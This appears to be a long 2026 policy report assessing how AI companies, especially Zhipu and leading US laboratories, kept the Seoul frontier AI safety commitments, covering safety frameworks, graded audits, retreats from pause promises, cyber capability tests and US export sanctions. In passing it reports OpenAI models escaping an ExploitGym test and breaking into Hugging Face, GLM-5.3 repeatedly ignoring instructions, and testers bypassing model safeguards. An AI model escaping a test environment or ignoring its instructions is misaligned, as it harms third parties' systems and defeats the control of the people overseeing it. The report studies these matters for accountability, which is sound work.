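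The pledge seems to have prompted some companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Nine more companies published one within ten months of the Seoul summit, before California passed SB 53. Some of them might have done so anyway, but a public deadline probably helped.

METR still counted 12 signatories with published frameworks in December 2025, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gave the same number in early 2026. Mistral and Zhipu still had none on 3 June 2026, the evidence cut-off for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No later count appears to cover the other six signatories without a framework, so one of them may have published one since.

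A company such as Inflection or 01.AI could argue that it no longer builds frontier models and has nothing to write a framework about. But writing one need not take a small company much work, since METR offers sample drafts, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories soon after the deadline. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, four of those ten had partly complied and six had fallen short. METR's list also omits six of the original signatories, so the companies with an F were probably Zhipu, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation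 Institute.

The Midas Project's grades reflect one small group's opinion of the documents and what it could learn about how companies applied them. They show that publishing a document was not enough to satisfy a critical reader. The group found the thresholds vague and incomplete even in the best frameworks.

xAI is a good example of the gap between publishing a framework and keeping the wider pledge. It met the February deadline only with a draft, promised a final version by 10 May 2025 and missed that date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. It did finish the document later that year. In July, however, it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish alongside a new model, according to Fortune (2025). The Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on what their models can do and how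 people should not use them. A simple count of frameworks puts xAI among the companies that complied.

### What the 12 frameworks promise

A framework that follows the Seoul text should set thresholds and say when the company would halt a release or halt development. METR's December 2025 comparison found thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published the central elements of commitments II and IV, even if a framework only has to mention an element for it to count.

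Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development. Cohere had none of the three elements. Its framework mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and barely addresses catastrophes.

Companies that set thresholds for the same danger word them differently. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, in the version METR compared, was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the help would lead to additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. None of these definitions includes a number, so two laboratories could get the same test results from the same model and reasonably disagree about whether it had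 crossed the threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, examined the wording much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from the way industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk. Each of the 780 scores came with a supporting quotation, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement.

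Under the criteria, a company first states how much harm it will accept and at what likelihood. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous, such as a test score, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the company stops.

On these criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

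| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive responsible for risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

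These percentages don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could keep its commitments and still score badly, because they don't require an internal audit or a risk executive. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies wrote, not what they did, and mainly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. But their finding on vague thresholds bears directly on the pledge, because Commitment II lets companies choose their own thresholds only if it is possible to tell when a model has crossed them. Several of the frameworks may fail that test.

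The study could not score any Chinese company because none had a framework to score. An earlier pledge gives some idea of how US companies behave when China is not involved. Researchers compared companies' public disclosures with the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, which no Chinese company had signed, and gave them an average score of 52 per cent. This does not show that companies kept their White House promises better than their Seoul ones, because the White House study checked whether companies had shown that they did specific things, while the Seoul study held them to the standards of a nuclear power station. But patchy follow-through was already a problem with voluntary AI pledges before Zhipu signed one.

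### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies four times. Unlike Stelling and colleagues, it also grades companies that have no framework. The institute is not neutral, and its chair, Max Tegmark, says that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), but outside experts do the grading. The seven reviewers for summer 2026 included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who had praised the Seoul thresholds in 2024.

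The reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The highest grade, an A+, is worth 4.3 points.

| Company | Country | Signed at Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
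| Anthropic | US | yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | China | yes | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | no | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | no | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | yes | F | F | 0.33 |

US companies received the four highest grades, but xAI, also a US company, finished below two Chinese companies even though it had published a framework and they had not. Signing the Seoul commitments was also a poor predictor of a company's grade. Zhipu, which signed, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral came last despite having signed.

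Zhipu's lowest grades were Fs in risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. It got a C- for harms its models cause now. It was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the survey. xAI ignored the survey for the first time.

Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" when asked about its framework. The "yet" was part of the printed option, so it does not show that Zhipu was preparing a framework. Zhipu said it had a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who worked on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round the safeguards. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing fast and much about the solutions remained uncertain.

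Zhipu's answers on emergencies were more impressive. It reported that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that in the past year it had tested this and held a live emergency drill. It also reported having a duty roster and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. If these answers are accurate, Zhipu has some of the measures that a safety framework would describe. But it has not told the public which test result would lead it to use them, or to abandon a model.

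Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only head of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This is a stronger public position than any of his US competitors took, but it does not set rules for Zhipu's own models.

The index is less useful for comparing companies with similar scores. The 0.01 gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is not meaningful, because reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked. The index also covers matters outside the Seoul commitments, such as military contracts and the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so DeepSeek's F does not reflect the risk-management policy that, according to Liu's report for Yicai, the company published on 3 December.

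### Public documents and private reports

All these audits would give a bad grade to a company that reported fully to its regulator but published nothing. This could be unfair to Chinese companies, because much of what they disclose goes to the CAC in filings that outsiders don't see. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell whether a company that shares little is also doing little. To reduce the bias, it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each area.

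The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly better grades than their documents alone would have earned, partly because both have safety teams. Private regulation also seems to have helped. The institute commented that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". But the reviewers harshly criticized relying on regulation, and described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

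Sharing a safety framework privately does not fulfil the Seoul promise, which was to publish one. Commitment VII lets a company withhold dangerous details and some commercial secrets, but not the whole framework. This also applies to Mistral, which has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have shown officials a document that the public has not seen. Even if it did, it would still have missed the Seoul deadline.

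The objection is stronger when applied to safety itself, because a company could be careful but secretive. However, Zhipu's compulsory filing does not have to cover severe risks, so unless Zhipu volunteered more than the rules require, the CAC's files would not provide the missing information either.

US companies also share some information only with officials, and their private reporting has gaps too. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded the risk level at which its own framework bars release. Google DeepMind said it aims to share such information with governments where appropriate.

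Scores based on documents can also overstate a company's safety practices, because the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute's summary lists the work as still in progress, and outsiders cannot verify which is correct. A company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would score higher in these audits than a careful company that wrote a mediocre one. Tests of the released models can partly correct for this.

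Audits of this kind may become harder to carry out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, found that 30 per cent of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points between the two years, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. IBM, which had no framework for severe risks, was one of two companies whose scores rose substantially.

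### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies also change their frameworks after publication, and the most important changes concern the promise to stop if risks become unacceptable. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called its framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped this promise.

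The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing regular risk reports. The second includes making a strong case, before going ahead, that a very powerful model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

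Three further commitments depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay the model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay its own until it does at least as well.
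- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a very high bar, meaning roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. The commitments also leave out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, a statement it added in April 2026.

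The company mainly argues that one careful developer can't make the world safe by stopping. It says that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models now pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial gave no clear answer before more powerful models arrived. Anthropic added that politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not provide some of the security its old policy might have required. It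 cited a RAND report's judgement that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the old promise was always weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version, published in 2023 and still in force when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Five months after signing, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow. Under the 2026 version, it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

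They were unhappy with the change at first but warmed to it on closer reading. They argue that a promise a company won't keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean an expensive pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can say the risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. It has kept its existing safeguards, and its risk reports also cover some models that only its own staff use.

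Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have given governments information that no report could. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency, and note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

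Anthropic's rewrite of its framework also removed references to cyber operations, which the previous version had listed only as something to keep under assessment. The framework set no threshold for hacking abilities when the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 over them less than four months later.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The reviewers accused the other three leading US laboratories of a similar retreat. OpenAI states in its framework that it does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and that a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. But according to one reviewer, the framework "leaves room for adjustments" to these requirements, depending on what competitors do.

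Google DeepMind had included such a condition since the week of the Seoul deadline. In its February 2025 framework, the company wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own use of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In December 2025, METR nevertheless counted version 3.0 of the framework among those with conditions for stopping both development and release. By June 2026, Google DeepMind had moved on to version 3.1, and a reviewer for the index judged that the company had effectively voided its earlier promises to pause. The two audits covered different versions and may also have used different standards for what counts as a promise.

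Meta's first framework said, in unusually blunt terms, "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But it promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Meta has since published a longer framework with more detail on how harm could occur and new provisions on loss of control. The reviewers welcomed those additions but found that Meta, too, had backed away from its commitment to pause development.

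A company can have good reasons for revising its framework, and outsiders need to know what they are. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a list of changes, outsiders have a hard time telling whether it has learned something or merely lowered its standards. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, which partly explains why its retreat attracted so much more attention than those of other companies.

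By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would support a pause under certain conditions, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had in January. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company has offered to go first, and none has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

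### Do the changes break commitment IV?

Commitment IV, as reproduced by AGORA, contains no exception for competitors. Anthropic's current policy makes one, and OpenAI's apparently leaves room for one.

The companies' best defence is the clause in the preamble that lets them change their approaches to all eight commitments, as long as they publicly explain why. Anthropic met that condition thoroughly by announcing the change, giving its reasons at length and keeping the old versions on its website.

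The word "approaches" is difficult to interpret. A better test or a new kind of safeguard is a different approach to keeping risk below a limit, and a revised limit arguably is too. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross its threshold for automated research if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but overall progress in AI was steady or slowing. This may be a sensible clarification or may simply suit the company, but the clause seems to allow it. A company that decides in advance that it may go ahead above the limit, however, gives up the result that the approaches were supposed to achieve. If the clause covered that as well, a signatory could escape any of the eight commitments by writing a good enough explanation. The stricter reading is therefore more convincing.

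A company can weaken its framework without releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic says it has not yet faced the situation it is preparing for, in which it would have to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals. There is no public evidence that any of the four companies has released a model above its own threshold and blamed a competitor. None of them has withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so on paper Anthropic is still bound by an unconditional promise that its own framework no longer contains.

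Under the new conditions, what other companies publish matters more. Suppose the hypothetical Californian company adopts Anthropic's terms and builds a model that could replace its whole research staff, but can't show that the model is safe. If no rival is close to building a similar model, it has to wait. If the Beijing company is about to release one and has published nothing about its safeguards, the Californian company may go ahead. If the Beijing company and every other rival with such a model could show that they had contained the risk, the Californian company would have to do the same before going ahead.

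As long as Zhipu has no public framework, a US competitor will struggle to find the "strong evidence" that would trigger this obligation. The same is true of xAI, because reviewers found that its framework doesn't connect a breached threshold to a release decision. Anthropic's condition covers every competitor with such a model, so if xAI built one, excellent frameworks from all the Chinese signatories would not be enough to meet it.

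## Safety tests of Chinese and US models, and Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3

Tests of released models can provide some evidence of a company's conduct, whatever its framework promises. Testers usually measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests. The Seoul commitments set no standard for either. Each company must keep risk below a threshold it sets itself, so a test can show that a company broke its promise only if the company has published its threshold.

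In 2026, outside testers published results for models from these nine developers, among others:

| Developer | Country | Signed at Seoul | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | yes | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | no | V4-Pro |
| Moonshot | China | no | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | China | no | Qwen3-VL |
| ByteDance | China | no | Doubao 1.8 |
| Anthropic | US | yes | Several Claude models, including Mythos Preview |
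| OpenAI | US | yes | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 |
| Google | US | yes | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | US | yes | Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4.5 |

All four US developers signed, but only one of the five Chinese developers did. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore mostly mean comparing US models with Chinese ones.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests of US and Chinese models. On standard safety benchmarks, two models from signatories, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave safe answers 91.59 and 88.06 per cent of the time on average, according to the study's project page, *A Safety Report*. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45 per cent on a test of social bias. That result has little bearing on the severe risks in the pledge, because a model can be free of bias and still help someone make a weapon.

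### What GLM-5.2 refused

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and two tests of its safeguards seem to contradict each other. SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' frameworks, found that the model refused none of the test's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could serve research or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests.

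The difference probably comes from how the testers worded their requests. All 30 of CAISI's requests had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack but had no openly malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them.

Security professionals, such as those who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, can have legitimate reasons to ask for help with hacking tasks. A developer may therefore accept a low refusal rate partly to help defenders, although this also helps attackers who hide their purpose.

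GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested, whose developers had not signed the pledge. This is weak evidence that Zhipu is more careful than its Chinese competitors, but one company is too few to show that the pledge is the reason. CAISI measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

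CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding safeguards, because people who download the weights get the model without them. It tested the US models with the protections that ordinary customers encounter, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. This is a reasonable comparison of what an attacker could use, but Zhipu's own online service may refuse more requests than CAISI's copy did. However, people who hold the weights can remove a model's refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

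CAISI is a US government agency and Zhipu's main competitors are American, but its report includes some findings favorable to Zhipu. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried took over GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent with emails, calendars and documents.

US signatories have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of widely applicable ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Zhipu, xAI and Google can still fix a weakness once they learn of it, because their models are closed.

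None of these results proves that a company released a model above its own threshold. Zhipu has not published a threshold, which is itself a breach and also makes a breach of commitment IV almost impossible to prove.

### How far behind the open models were

Safeguards matter more when a model is more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones requiring an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

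AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Running the attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. The network had no defenders, so real companies would be harder targets.

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed models. Such a gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equivalent. Safeguards barely hindered the testers with either open model.

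Before August 2026, open models still struggled with the hardest parts of an attack. GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of long attack scenarios but completed none of them, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code. The best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, reached it 20 times on average, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI described these results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

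### Zhipu holds back GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. The company said it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026).

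Zhipu had built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. It had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The biggest improvement was in exploiting flaws. These are the scores Zhipu published:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
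| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was level with the best US models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Zhipu ran most of the tests itself. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, points out that Zhipu does not list the two US models among those it tested on ExploitGym. But there is no sign that Zhipu greatly exaggerated its results. CAISI measured a score of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, fairly close to Zhipu's 24.4 per cent.

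The delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the day of the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter. On its own service, Zhipu screened users' requests, monitored the model's written reasoning, and reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it released the weights.

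Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in response on 17 August that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI was in a weak position to criticise, since its own closed models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier when they escaped from a test on ExploitGym.

Zhipu released the weights in late August. Noze dates the upload to 25 August, three days before the company's deadline, which would make the delay 11 days. The licence adds one safety condition. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $10 billion a year, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Zhipu some say over how the largest cloud companies offer the model, but it doesn't stop a criminal group from running it.

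Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, while those of GLM-5.3 were still on hold. It had been offering Flash anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, and it released the weights under a standard open licence as soon as it confirmed the model's identity in August. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, almost five times as often as GLM-5.3. Flash has less than half as many parameters, so Zhipu may have considered it less dangerous. It is unclear whether Flash went through a safety evaluation.

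### What Zhipu tested before the release

In the best-documented outside work on GLM-5.3, testers used the model to look for bugs in software. They included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These results show that the model could be very useful to defenders, but they don't measure how much it would help an attacker or how well its safeguards would hold.

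Zhipu also said that selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before broader access. It is unclear whether these partners were the same organisations, what they tested or whether any of them advised against releasing the weights. The model card describes in detail how Zhipu ran its benchmarks, but includes no results from the safety evaluation and no threshold.

Interconnects quotes Zhipu as promising to publish the full weights "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete". Zhipu did not say that the model had to pass the evaluations, or what result would lead it to withhold the weights. It might have postponed the release after a bad result, but it had already announced the date.

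### What others found afterwards

Several outside testers examined GLM-5.3 after its weights were public. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simulated attackers usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, while the same techniques failed against the protected Claude models. They concluded that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although they accepted that it could also help defenders.

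Anthropic competes with Zhipu and designed the comparison, so its judgement needs support from others. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 provide some support, because they found that the model also helped to develop attacks when the request was not openly malicious. But the tests covered an earlier model, and Zhipu says it added safeguards to GLM-5.3 that reject malicious requests.

The evidence on capabilities is more consistent. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the news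 site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into one index, on which GLM-5.3 was where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These tests came too late for Zhipu to consider them, as commitment I asks where appropriate, before it released the weights.

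### GLM-5.3 and commitments I to IV

Zhipu partly followed Commitment I. It measured the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights, found a large increase and involved outsiders, but it cited only cybersecurity when explaining the delay. It is unknown whether Zhipu also tested GLM-5.3 for help with biological weapons. CAISI had found that the previous model answered more sensitive questions in this area than its US counterparts.

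Zhipu's record is weakest on commitment II. It described GLM-5.3 as risky enough to delay, which suggests it had some idea of what level of ability called for extra care. But it did not publish that level, or a higher one at which it would refuse to release the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released a model that scored 80 per cent on ExploitBench.

Zhipu also adopted several of the kinds of mitigations that commitment III describes, including refusal training, request screening and restricted access to sensitive features. Screening and restricted access work only on servers that Zhipu controls, so an evaluation of the online service would be a poor measure of the risk of releasing the weights. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 addresses this problem.

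Under commitment IV, the decision to release a model should depend on whether the remaining risk is below a threshold set in advance. Zhipu may have made such a judgement privately. In public, it set a date, evaluated the model and then released it. The two-week pause would fit the commitment much better if it could have ended in a decision to withhold the weights, but Zhipu hasn't shown whether that was possible.

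### Why Zhipu waited

Zhipu was the first Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments and is the first Chinese laboratory known to have publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. The sharp rise in hacking ability explains the delay better than the commitments do, because Zhipu was already bound by them when it released GLM-5.2 in June, and Wagner's remark implies that it did not publicly delay that model on safety grounds. The pledge could still have made Zhipu's managers more willing to respond to the rise, though the parts of the announcement that Interconnects quotes do not mention Seoul.

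Zhipu had other reasons to appear careful. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong since January, was also planning to raise more money through a second listing in Shanghai. A short delay would have reassured officials and investors without hurting its business much, especially since paying subscribers could already use the model. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the pledge works, though Zhipu's concern may have been sincere.

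### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision four months earlier, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to similarly capable models.

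This was a much stronger restriction than Zhipu's. Anthropic kept the weights, and it opened Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards that it could still update or switch off. Zhipu's partners had two weeks at most before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

The central idea of commitments II and IV is that companies apply limits they have announced beforehand, and neither case shows a company doing so. Anthropic's framework no longer mentioned hacking by April, so its decision, like Zhipu's, did not follow from a published threshold for hacking ability. Both companies judged a new model unusually dangerous and decided for themselves how to respond, though Anthropic's response was more cautious.

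The two releases also show how much time one company's caution can give defenders. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, and Zhipu reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. The tests used different set-ups, so the models may not be as close in ability as their scores are. If they are, defenders had between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement before anyone could download a model with similar skill at exploiting flaws.

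Cautious releases may also help competitors catch up. Interconnects argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often take months to release a finished model while Zhipu probably takes days, and that Chinese laboratories use the extra time to keep improving their models. It says SpaceX's xAI, a US signatory, is probably closer to the Chinese laboratories in release speed.

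## Sanctions, export controls and talks between the two governments

Zhipu had been under US export sanctions for 19 months when it delayed GLM-5.3. Zhipu and OpenAI made the same Seoul commitments, but the Chinese and US governments each treat the other's AI industry as a security concern. Both governments have been tightening the rules on what their companies may send abroad, and these rules can cover technical information about a dangerous model.

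### Zhipu on the Entity List

On 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department added ten Zhipu companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive US technology without a licence. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments eight months earlier. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives one reason, that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It cites no evidence, names no military customer and does not mention the pledge.

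Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide which organisations go on the list. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis", in a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full. The company said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own technology for every stage of building a large model. It promised to keep competing worldwide while "adhering to the highest safety standards". It did not address the military allegation in detail.

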